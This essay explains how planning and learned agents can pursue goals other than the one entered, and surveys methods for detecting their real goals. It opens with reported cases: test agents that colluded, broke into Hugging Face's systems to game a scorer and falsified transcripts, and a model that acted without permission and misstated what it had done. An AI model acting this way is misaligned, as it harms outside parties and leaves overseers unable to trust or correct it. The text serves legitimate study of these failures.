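The agents in these simulations traded pretend stocks. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent's task was to use a particular weakness in a particular test program to obtain a secret string called a flag, and no task involved Hugging Face.

OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

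Many of the agents had tasks that a mistake had made impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Most agents had already got their flag by cheating, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got it. The scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

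The agents were given the goal of exploiting the test program, but what many of them did is best explained by a different goal, making the scorer record a pass. The two goals lead to the same behaviour when a task can be solved honestly, just as "get the coin" and "go right" did in CoinRun, but they led to different behaviour on the impossible tasks. An agent that cared only about the assigned task could have reported that it was stuck. METR found that the agents joined in the attack despite recognising that it was out of scope, so they had not simply misunderstood the assignment.

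CoinRun's reward was correct, whereas OpenAI's training may have rewarded the wrong thing. The company found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced them. So a faulty reward probably taught some of this behaviour, which persisted in an evaluation where it was no longer rewarded.

OpenAI reports that some agents strayed even further from their assignments, no longer reasoning about their own tasks and working on whatever might help the group. It also reports that agents did not consistently distrust goals they received from other agents. This looks like a more serious form of the inherited drift that Menon and colleagues produced, since in both cases the text around an agent influenced it more than its instructions did.

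The finding that the agents went outside their tasks is much firmer than any explanation of why they did. The evidence about their motives comes largely from the reasoning they wrote down, and METR had to rely on AI tools that it describes as often unreliable to read much of it. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated.

In the second case, a model seems to have pursued its assigned task too hard. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, published on 28 September 2026, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model fell short in tests of whether it follows human intent. It went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools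 or services when this could be unsafe.

A delivery robot would do something similar if it found the lift locked and took a key card from someone's desk. It would still be delivering the parcel to B. If the operator had told it to use only its own card, it would be pursuing only part of the entered goal. If nobody had mentioned cards, taking the card would be a side effect. A clearer instruction would help only in the second case.

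Jain described a trade-off in the Journal's report, and Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* covers it in more detail. Developers want a model to stay within its scope but also to keep working when it meets difficulties. GPT-6.1 Astra showed less of what OpenAI calls laziness. Training that discourages giving up may also teach a model to treat a limit as another difficulty to overcome, and OpenAI names persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as one cause of the Hugging Face attack. GPT-6.1 Astra was also less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, which makes it harder for a user to notice that it has gone too far.

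### Whether explicit search removes the problem

One response is to go back to explicit search, where the program reads the goal directly. This works for A* with hand-written files. But planners for more complicated environments use learned parts in their search, and each of these parts can favour outcomes other than the entered goal.

A learned value function has the most influence. A planner that can look only $k$ moves ahead often scores a plan by the reward it predicts within those moves plus an estimate $V$ of everything that comes later:

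$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \gamma^{t-1}\, r(s_t, g) + \gamma^k\, V(s_k, g)$$

Suppose the operator sends the robot to C, which is 8 moves away, and the planner looks 3 moves ahead. No plan it considers reaches C, so every reward term is 0 and the choice depends only on $V$. If $V$ has learned to give higher values to blue doors, it might give 0.6 to the corridor that leads to B and 0.5 to the one that leads to C. The robot then sets off for B. It replans after every move, but with the same $V$, so it may never get close enough to C for any plan to include the real reward.

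With the same bad estimates, A* would still reject B at its goal test, and it would finish the plan before the robot moved. A planner that acts on unfinished plans lacks this protection.

Langosco and colleagues found a value function of this kind in their CoinRun agent. Its training method used two networks, an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated future reward. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no clear difference. The actor had learned something different from the critic. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it went through all 114 times it got there, although the critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. A planner that used this critic to score its plans would probably have headed for the wall and stayed there. The evidence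 is indirect, since the CoinRun agent didn't search, but it shows that a correct reward can produce a critic that gives the wrong outcome the highest value.

Many planners also use a learned *proposal generator*, because they can't consider every sequence of actions. The search can choose only from what the generator suggests. Suppose the generator has learned from old deliveries and suggests going round the vase once in every hundred attempts. If the planner samples 20 suggestions, the chance that none of them goes round the vase is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. Even a plan evaluator that gives the vase its proper weight then has no good plan to choose. If the program picks the best plan available, the robot goes through the gap.

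Even a fixed score can depend on a learned component. If V-JEPA 2's encoder gave two different parcels almost the same features, the planner would count delivering either one as success.

#### Byrnes on model-based agents

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers a future, much more capable agent with a learned world model, a planner, an actor and a critic. He thinks the central danger lies in the ordinary case, where every part does its job. The planner finds a plan, the critic rates it highly and the actor carries it out, but the result is a catastrophe because the critic gives high ratings to the wrong things. He calls this an unsolved problem.

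Others worry that the world model could contain a hidden planning agent with its own goals. Byrnes thinks this is unlikely. If programmers build a part specifically to model the world, its training will search through plausible world models rather than the far larger set of all possible programs. Finding a complete planner in that larger set would also be a very inefficient way to get abilities the programmers have already built in.

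In his account, the critic works roughly like a table of good and bad associations, each shaped by past rewards. It adds up the associations of everything a plan involves. A goal typed at run time would therefore influence such an agent only through the critic. The robot would go to C because doing what the operator types has led to reward before, and it might stop following typed goals where other associations were stronger.

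Byrnes at first described the danger as a difference between the critic's values and the reward function. Another researcher objected that the two are supposed to differ. If an agent gets a reward for being high up, a good critic gives the top of a slide a low value because the agent will soon be at the bottom. The useful comparison is between the critic's estimate and the total reward that actually follows, and Byrnes accepted this correction.

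A second objector to his view suggested that the goal could move to another part of the system. An agent may plan better if it first considers what its goals are, so its critic could learn to rely on whatever answer the world model gives. The agent would then be optimising a belief about its goal, which could be wrong. Byrnes replied that the critic still determines whether such thoughts count as good or bad. Designers of a planner that takes its goal at run time want the critic to rely on the world model to some extent, but this helps only if the world model's belief about the goal matches what the operator entered.

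## Finding out which goal a system pursues

An engineer can read A*'s goal in its code. With a trained system, the engineer has to infer the goal from what the system does or from the numbers inside its network. *General agents contain world models* relates three things to one another: a world model, a goal and a policy. Given two of them, a researcher can try to work out the third:

| Method | Starts from | Works out |
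|---|---|---|
| Planning | World model and goal | Policy |
| Inverse planning | World model and policy | Goal |
| World-model extraction | Policy and its goals | World model |

Inverse planning, called inverse reinforcement learning when the goal is a reward function, tries to identify a system's goal directly. World-model extraction takes the goals as known, but it helps distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong world model. For example, a robot may go to the wrong place because it has the wrong goal or because its model of the corridors is wrong.

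### Why behaviour underdetermines the goal

Suppose the shortest route to C starts like the direct route to B, through the door and the gap, and turns off in the hall. An observer who knows the building watches the robot and wants to know where it is going. Inverse planning starts with a probability for each candidate goal $g$ and multiplies it by the probability of the observed moves under that goal:

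$$P(g \mid a_1, \dots, a_t) \;\propto\; P(g) \prod_{i=1}^{t} P(a_i \mid s_i, g)$$

Suppose the observer considers B and C equally likely and expects the robot to make the best move nine times in ten. The first three moves have a probability of $0.9^3 = 0.729$ under either goal, so the odds are still even when the robot reaches the hall. Turning towards C then has a probability of 0.9 under goal C and 0.1 under goal B, so if the robot does this, the probability of C rises to 90%.

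Watching the whole trip reveals the robot's destination but leaves much of its goal unknown. Suppose the reward function gives 10 for a delivery to B, subtracts 1 for each step and subtracts a penalty $v$ for a broken vase. The direct route scores $6 - v$ and the detour scores 4. If the robot takes the direct route, we learn only that $v$ is less than 2. The robot may ignore the vase altogether or give it almost enough weight to justify the detour.

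In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out an even more basic problem: a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with anything a system does. Doubling every reward also doesn't change which policies are optimal.

The observer also has to assume something about the robot's competence. A robot that perfectly maximises a reward function behaves exactly like one that perfectly minimises the negative of that function, so the same behaviour fits both a competent robot and a completely incompetent one with the opposite goal. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that preferring simple explanations isn't enough to identify the right combination of goal and competence. Inverse planning therefore needs an assumption from outside the data, usually that the system is roughly good at getting what it pursues.

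### How varied environments narrow the candidates

Each new environment adds another inequality. If an engineer opens a shortcut that reduces the way round to 5 steps, that route scores 5. The robot takes it if $5 > 6 - v$, that is, if $v$ is more than 1. A robot that goes round with the shortcut but takes the direct route without it must have a $v$ between 1 and 2.

*General agents contain world models* cites a general result from 2016 by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, that observers can determine a reward function, up to its scale, only if they know the optimal policy in several environments. If rewards can depend on moves as well as places, observers also can't detect some bonuses, because a penalty for leaving a room can cancel a bonus for entering it. This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of behaviour, since reward functions that differ only in these ways lead to the same choices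 in every environment.

The same approach can separate goals that have nothing to do with numerical weights. Suppose B has a blue door and is also the drop-off point nearest to the loading bay. The operator enters B every time, and the engineer changes the building or the starting point:

| Candidate goal | Old building | Blue door now at C, not B | Robot starts next to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The point the operator enters | B | B | B |
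| The blue door | B | C | B |
| The nearest drop-off point | B | B | D |

Two tests are enough to separate the three candidates. If each test ruled out half of the remaining candidates, ten tests would reduce a thousand to about one. But the engineer has to think of door colour before testing it.

An engineer testing a planner that accepts goals can also vary the goal input. Menon and colleagues did this by rewriting the system prompt mid-run, and two models carried on as before. The test takes very little effort and requires no theory about what else the system might be pursuing. It can show that the input has no effect, but not what the system is pursuing instead.

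### Scoring how well a goal explains behaviour

Real systems make mistakes, so an observer needs to know how well a candidate goal fits imperfect behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for this called *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). The paper starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do.

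To calculate the score for a utility function $U$, one first needs to know how a system that pursues $U$ would behave at each level of competence. For each level, MacDermott and colleagues choose the most random policy that achieves it, because that adds the fewest other assumptions. In a standard decision problem with states and actions, these policies have the form

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) \;\propto\; e^{\,\beta\, Q_\beta(s,a)}$$

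where $Q_\beta(s,a)$ is the value of an action if the system goes on behaving in the same way afterwards. With $\beta = 0$ the system acts at random, and with a very large $\beta$ it almost always takes the best action. The program picks the $\beta$ that best predicts the observed policy $\pi$ and compares the prediction with a random guess among the $|A|$ actions:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

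MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that has cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy does the same, and its average log-probability for the mouse's moves is −0.50. A coin flip would give −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. Longer tasks allow higher scores because each decision adds evidence.

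The score has some desirable properties. Doubling the utility function doesn't change it, and it is zero for anything the system can't influence. However, it doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, although one could give such cases a minus sign.

For a planner with a goal input, the utility function has to include that input. Suppose the operator enters B or C equally often and the robot always obeys. If $U$ depends only on where the robot ends up, the best prediction is a coin flip and the score is 0. If $U$ rewards a match between the entered point and the final position, the score is 0.69. If the robot always went to B instead, the first kind of utility function would score 0.69 and the second would score 0. In this simple case, the score clearly distinguishes a robot that uses its goal input from one that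 ignores it.

#### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping off the cliff between them. Wind pushes it one square further towards the cliff on 30% of moves. The reward is 10 at the goal, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

One experiment enlarged the goal region from one square to four and scored an optimal agent twice at each size. One score was for the reward the agent had received, and the other was for the best-fitting reward a small neural network could find.

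| Goal squares | Score for the given reward | Score for the reward the network found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The first score mostly falls as the task gets easier, because many policies do well at an easy task, which makes success weaker evidence of a goal. The second score stays high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a reward for those squares alone predicted its moves better than the reward it was given. An observer who picked the best-scoring goal would therefore have chosen one that was too narrow, and made wrong predictions if something had blocked the nearest squares.

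A second experiment used agents that took a random action on some moves and the best action on the rest. When one move in ten was random, the score was 2.4 for the given reward and 26.1 for the reward the network found. When five in ten were random, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9. The large difference in the first case is probably because the measure models serious mistakes as much rarer than minor ones. When these agents acted randomly, they were as likely to pick a disastrous action as a harmless one. A system that is nearly perfect but occasionally makes a disastrous move may therefore get a poor score for the goal it actually pursues.

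The measure also does not reliably distinguish a system's goal from the means to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through some intermediate variables, it scores at least as high for those variables as for the outcome. If the robot can please its operator only by moving the parcel, it will score at least as high for the parcel's position as for pleasing the operator. Keys caused a similar problem in the keys-and-chests game, where the difference between means and end showed up only when keys became plentiful.

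Someone also has to choose which variables to measure. If those variables are the system's own actions, any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score, so MacDermott and colleagues don't recommend scoring a language model on its own text. The chosen variables may also leave out what the system is pursuing. The calculation requires running many policies in the environment, which may take too much computing power in large environments. All the published tests were small enough to run on a laptop.

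### Extracting a world model from an agent's choices

When a system's policy and goals are known, one can instead try to infer its model of the environment. *General agents contain world models* proves that a goal-conditioned policy that does well enough at many multi-step goals must contain an approximate model of its environment, and that an outsider can recover this model just by entering goals and watching the first action the policy takes for each.

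The theorem describes an agent by its failure rate $\delta$ and its goal depth $n$. The failure rate compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ achieves it with probability at least $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. The goal depth is the largest number of subgoals in a sequence for which this bound holds. The goals are temporal-logic formulas built from "now", "next" and "eventually", and an agent may have a choice between several sequences.

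Let $P$ be the true probability that an action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and let $\hat P$ be the estimate recovered from the agent. Theorem 1 states that for $n > 1$

$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.24 when the goal depth $n$ is 11, and about 0.075 when $n = 101$. A worse agent, with $\delta = 0.9$, can match the 0.075 bound if it handles goals of depth about 900.

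#### How the either-or queries work

Suppose the building has a sticky door that opens in 70% of attempts and swings shut again afterwards. The engineer doesn't know this number but suspects that the robot's policy reflects it. The engineer enters a goal with two alternatives:

- flash the green light first, then push the door five times and have it open at most $k$ times
- flash the red light first, then push the door five times and have it open more than $k$ times

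The robot has to commit itself with its first action, so the light shows which alternative it is pursuing. The engineer repeats the query with larger and larger $k$. For an optimal robot, the answers are:

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.998 | Red |
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.969 | Red |
| 2 | 0.163 | 0.837 | Red |
| 3 | 0.472 | 0.528 | Red |
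| 4 | 0.832 | 0.168 | Green |

The robot switches at $k = 4$, and the algorithm estimates $P$ as $(4 - 0.5)/5 = 0.7$. The exact match is lucky, because five pushes allow only a few different estimates. A robot with $\delta = 0.2$ could switch at $k = 3$, where the two chances are close, and the estimate would be 0.5. Each push counts as two subgoals (getting to the door and pushing it, then seeing the result) and the light counts as one, so five pushes correspond to a depth of 11.

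This resembles the vase penalty example, where the engineer found a weight in the goal by varying the length of a detour until the robot's choice changed. Here the engineer varies the goal until the choice changes, and learns a fact about the world.

The proof assumes a competent agent that sees the whole state and never acts at random. It also assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. A building with a vase in it violates this last condition, because a broken vase stays broken.

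#### The test on small agents

The researchers tried out the method in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, ten agents for each amount, and used a simplified form of the query. The average error in the recovered probabilities was:

| Goal depth in the queries | After 500 training steps | After 2,000 | After 10,000 |
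|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The method still worked fairly well, which suggests that good average performance may be enough. Deeper queries helped little with agents that had only 500 steps of experience, presumably because the remaining error came from the agents themselves. These agents planned with an explicit world model, which the extraction program couldn't access. The experiment therefore tests the extraction, but it doesn't show that trained networks without such a component acquire an accurate model.

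#### Weaker assumptions and short-sighted agents

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the conditions. The agent may act at random, provided $\delta$ is less than ½. (With a larger $\delta$, it could choose its light by flipping a coin every time and reveal nothing.) For $N$ pushes of the door, the bound becomes

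$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)\,L}{N}} + \frac{2L}{3N} + \frac{1}{N}, \qquad L = \log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

With $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this gives 0.59 at a depth of 11, which is useless, and 0.12 at a depth of 101. Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that don't act at random, goals with a choice of only two sequences are enough, such as "the door opens three times in a row, or it stays shut five times in a row".

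The result also holds when the agent can't see the whole state, but the proof shows that the theorem requires little of an agent. After the first action, moving at random is optimal for these goals because the agent has unlimited time, so only the first choice depends on what it knows. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking time might make the result false. The goals also refer to true states, so an agent may achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it wouldn't always need to know the underlying world.

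An agent that cares only about the next state doesn't need a world model, because it only has to know which action is best. *General agents contain world models* proves that even a perfect agent of this kind may make choices that reveal nothing about the probabilities of their outcomes. For example, if every action gives a robot the same chance of opening a door, every choice is optimal, so the robot's choices can be the same whether that chance is 1% or 99%.

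#### What a checker could do with the model

In *General agents need world models*, a conference summary of the work, Richens, Abel and colleagues suggest using an extracted model to verify an agent's plans and behaviour. A plan checker such as VAL needs a domain file, and nobody may be able to write one for a trained robot's environment. With an extracted model, the checker could simulate the robot's plan, find that the sticky door makes the robot late in 30% of cases, and reject the plan. This would be most valuable where the robot knows more about its environment than its engineers do.

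An extracted model can also show what an agent gets wrong. If the agent consistently acts well given its own beliefs, the same method recovers those beliefs, including false ones. If an engineer has measured 70% for the door but extracts 20%, the robot's false belief likely explains its odd detours.

However, the extraction assumes that the robot is pursuing the goals entered. If it has instead learned to prefer red lights, it flashes red for every $k$, and the algorithm returns 0.9. The engineer can see that this differs from the measured 70%, but can't tell from the number alone whether the robot has a false belief about doors or prefers red. Swapping the two lights would distinguish these explanations.

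The recovered model can also miss rare accidents. If an action breaks something in one case out of a thousand, the error bound for $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$ is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability, so the recovered risk could be zero. Because the engineer has to name the states in each query, the method also can't detect damage to a vase that nobody thought to include.

### Looking for the goal inside a network

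A network's behaviour depends on its internal numbers, so a researcher could look for the goal there. Wentworth's 2022 proposal to "retarget the search" would go further and replace the goal as well. It depends on two assumptions:

1. Training produces a general-purpose search procedure inside the network, and this procedure takes its goal from somewhere that researchers can identify.
2. The network also has an internal concept that would make a suitable goal, such as what the user intends.

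Researchers would find the concept and the search, then make the concept the search's goal. They would change only the outermost goal, because the search still needs subgoals, such as reaching Sacramento on the way to Seattle. If this worked, the system would pursue the goal they chose, and they would only have to worry about whether it was the right one. Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong goal could be catastrophic. But even without replacing the goal, developers who could read it could stop and retrain a system that had learned the wrong one.

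#### Are the shortcuts specific to the goal?

One critic of the proposal argued that a fast search depends on its heuristics, and that A* heuristics are very specific to the setting and the goal. Replacing the goal would leave the system with a heuristic for the old goal. If the robot's network had learned how far every square is from B and the goal were changed to C, the search would keep exploring the squares near B.

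Wentworth replied that programs can automatically generate a heuristic for each new goal by relaxing the problem. PDDL planners already do this with $h^{\max}$, so he is right about symbolic search.

Another critic pointed to the chess program Stockfish. Much of its strength comes from knowledge about winning, such as tables of solved endgames. That knowledge would be useless if Stockfish's goal were instead to have as many pawns as possible. The critic argued that training favours specialised shortcuts because they are much faster. Wentworth accepted that this happens in narrow systems, but argued that such systems won't be generally intelligent and that generally intelligent ones pose most of the risk.

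Both arguments seem reasonable to me. Wentworth's implies that researchers should find one procedure with a replaceable goal in trained networks, whereas his critics' implies that they should find many habits, each tied to its own goal.

#### A maze, a box puzzle and a survival game

The evidence so far comes from small networks in games. In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a network trained to find cheese in mazes. They found parts that tracked the cheese's location, and they could partly control where the agent went by changing the numbers there. The agent made mistakes in new mazes because it relied on an internal feature that matched the true goal imperfectly. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to read a goal from a network, but "go to this place" is about the simplest goal there is, and the experiment doesn't show that the agent searched for a route.

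Clearer evidence of search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get them stuck. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues, and Thomas Bush and colleagues, examined a network that had learned to play it without a built-in planner. They found that training had produced a planner that uses a form of *bidirectional search*, building plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares. They couldn't test whether its goal is replaceable, because Sokoban has only one goal.

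Bush therefore turned to Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game with many possible tasks. *Searching for Goals* describes two attempts to retarget an agent with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps. In the first, Bush used *linear probes*, simple formulas trained to predict something from a network's internal activity. The probes predicted the agent's likely subgoals accurately, but so did probes given only the game screen's data. What the agent would do next was often obvious from its surroundings, so the probes' success was no evidence that the network represented a goal. Changing the network's activity along the directions the probes had found didn't make the agent pursue anything else.

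The second attempt worked better. Bush trained copies of the agent further on other rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows. He then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Moving between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to make the original agent as good at the new task as the retrained copy.

Bush concludes that the agent has reflexes that can be at least partly retargeted, but no long-horizon reasoning that can be pointed at a new goal. Each task seemed to have its own set of weights, and he found no common place where he could write in a goal. To make the agent pursue something new, he first had to train a copy to do it. This fits the critics' picture better than Wentworth's. But the agent was small and had always trained on the same reward, so its training did little to favor a replaceable goal. Training would favor one much more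 in a planner that receives a different goal in every run.

#### Probing language-model agents

Language-model agents are closer to such planners. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of an agent's behaviour with probes of its internal activity, because an agent that fails a behavioural test may have the goal but lack the ability to achieve it.

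The probes recovered plans several actions long from the network, along with a rough map of the agent's surroundings that included its own position and the goal's. The researchers could then compare the agent's moves with its own map and plans. If the delivery robot turns left because its internal map wrongly puts B on the left, it is still pursuing B. If its map correctly puts B on the right and it still turns left, it may well be pursuing something else. World-model extraction can also help distinguish these cases, but it requires the agent to accept strange goals about doors and lights.

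Probes can also mislead, as the Craftax study illustrates. A goal that appears in the agent's instructions will leave traces in the network, whether or not the agent acts on it. To show that a trace affects behaviour, researchers have to change it and see whether the agent acts differently, as they did with the cheese.

### Which mismatches each method would catch

The methods fail in different places, so which one to use depends on the suspected fault:

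| Method | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse planning in varied environments | A robot that goes to blue doors, once someone moves the blue door | Goals that differ only in conditions nobody tested |
| Goal-directedness score | A goal input that has little effect on actions | A second goal that fits the recorded runs equally well |
| World-model extraction | False beliefs about what common actions do | A wrong goal, unless someone already knows the true probabilities |
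| Probes and interventions | A goal or plan that the network stores in a readable form, even before the agent acts on it | Goals spread over many reflexes, or stored in a form the probe can't read |

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a pass from the scorer. On tasks they could solve honestly, neither inverse planning nor a goal-directedness score could have revealed this goal, because an honest solution would also have earned a pass. OpenAI revealed it by accident when it gave the agents impossible tasks. A developer could include a few such tasks on purpose, in an environment the agents can't escape, and look for agents that report being stuck.

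A system that recognises a test and behaves differently during it would defeat all the behavioural methods. Only the method in the last row of the table might work on such a system, and so far it has succeeded mostly on mazes and puzzles.

Planners that accept any goal also take more work to check, because evidence that the robot pursues B when someone enters B doesn't show that it will pursue D, particularly if D was rare in training. With A*, researchers can check every goal at once by reading the code. To do the same for a trained planner, they would need to find a single mechanism that handles all its goals, and the Craftax agent didn't have one.

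## How strong search exploits errors

A planner can read the right goal and still choose a bad plan, because the scores it compares contain errors. The plan with the best score tends to be one whose score is too high, and searching through more plans makes the planner more likely to find one whose score is far too high.

### Why the winning plan disappoints

Suppose the delivery robot's planner compares 100 plans that are all equally good. Each score is the plan's true value plus a random error from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors roughly cancel out across the 100 plans, but the planner picks the highest score, which here belongs to the plan with the largest error. On average, the winner's score is too high by:

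| Plans compared | Average error in the winner's score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

Decision analysts call this the *optimiser's curse*. When plans differ in true value, part of the top-scoring plan's lead is real. If true values and errors follow bell curves of equal width, about half the lead is real, so a longer search still finds better plans, although their true values fall short of their scores.

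Search does serious damage when a world model's errors can be larger than the differences between good plans. No route to B takes fewer than 4 steps, which limits how much one good route can improve on another, but the model's errors can be any size. Suppose one plan in a thousand fails, yet the model rates it above every plan that works. A planner that samples 10 plans has about a 1% chance of finding and choosing such a plan, rising to about 10% with 100 samples and 63% with 1,000. A planner that samples too few plans may miss the good routes, so success can rise with more search at first and then fall.

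### Errors in the model and errors in the score

The robot might go through the gap because its world model wrongly predicts that it will fit, or because the score has no term for the vase. If the model is wrong, the outcome differs from the prediction, and the program can detect this and replan. If the score is wrong, the outcome can match the prediction exactly, so the program finds nothing to correct and a person has to notice the problem. The CoinRun critic that gave its highest values to the end wall would have caused this second kind of error.

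*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects cases of both kinds. Simulated swimmers gained free energy from errors in how the simulator handled collisions, which is a fault in the model. A program playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners went in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly instead of finishing the race. The game worked as intended, but its points didn't match what the designers wanted.

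Improving the world model fixes only the first kind of error. If a route through the gap has the best score, a planner with a perfect model will find it more reliably.

### Plans that work only in the model

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how search exploits a learned world model. Their main planner searches the same way as V-JEPA 2's, with 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds. They ran the current plan in a simulator after every round.

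In a task called Wall, the agent has to go through a door between two rooms. The plan succeeded on 56% of problems after 11 rounds of search, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted distance to the goal kept falling while the success rate declined. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that the plan had solved after at least one round.

The trouble came from the training data, in which the agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, and the search settled on oversized actions whose effects the model mispredicted. The model's error on held-out data still looked normal. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) explains that this can happen because a test measures the error on sampled inputs, while an optimiser keeps returning to action sequences that the error makes look better than they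 are. A low prediction error therefore doesn't rule out this failure, even though prediction error was a good forecast of average success for the RoboJEPA robots.

The model's own score did not help identify the bad plans. When one failed plan and one successful plan from Wall were compared by score, the ranking was correct about 51% of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists extreme actions as a sign that a planner is relying on a model outside its training data. Ranking plans by their largest action was correct 61% of the time on Wall but only 50% on Cube, a robot-arm task where nearly all the actions were ordinary in size and only their combination misled the model.

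Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, compared with at most 8% in the other six. By contrast, *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports that a wider search with the same score raised success. Replanning helped further, raising success from 77.1% to 91.0% on a maze task called PointMaze. It also helped on Wall, where the planner reached 88% with its second plan under the standard protocol, which stops each search after ten rounds. These tasks were simulated, and a failed first plan did no lasting harm.

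How much a planner exploits errors also depends on its search method. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, studied planners that calculate how a small change to each action would affect the score, then adjust all the actions to improve it. On PointMaze, these planners reduced the predicted distance to the goal but not the real distance. A planner that samples action sequences showed practically no such gap. Tian and colleagues also found no lost problems for sampling on PointMaze, but the results on Wall show that sampling isn't safe in general.

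### What the remedies achieve

One established remedy is to train several world models, called an *ensemble*, and penalise plans on which they disagree. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes disagreement as a sign that the models are extrapolating beyond their training data. The score of a plan $a$ becomes

$$\text{score}(a) = \bar R(a) - \kappa\, u(a)$$

where $\bar R(a)$ is the average reward the models predict, $u(a)$ is the variance of their predictions and $\kappa$ sets the size of the penalty. This helps only if the models make different mistakes. If they all learned from the same faulty position records, they may agree on the same wrong prediction.

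Tian and colleagues compared an ensemble with other remedies on Wall, without replanning:

| Change to the planner or model | Success on Wall |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Three times as many samples per round | 45% |
| Limit actions to the range in the training data | 52% |
| Stop the search early | 56% |
| Penalise disagreement among five models | 61% |
| Round-trip check | 76% |
| Retrain on corrected position records | 82–85% |

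The paper proposes a *round-trip check*, in which a small network estimates the total action needed to get from one predicted state to the next. The planner then penalises any plan whose actions don't add up to this total. The check adds at most 3.1% to the planning time, and it raised success on Cube from 64% to 79%. It didn't significantly help planners that rarely lost solved problems, and success for one of these fell from 67% to 52%. Developers should therefore test a planner in a simulator before adding the check.

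Another approach is to train the model on the planner's mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues ran the plans of their gradient-based planner in a simulator, recorded what really happened and retrained the model on the results. They also tried *adversarial training*, which slightly alters the states and actions in recorded data in whatever way most increases the model's error, then trains the model to predict the original outcome anyway. With replanning, the success rates were:

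| Task | Original model | Trained on the planner's own plans | Adversarial training | Original model with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (pushing an object) | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |

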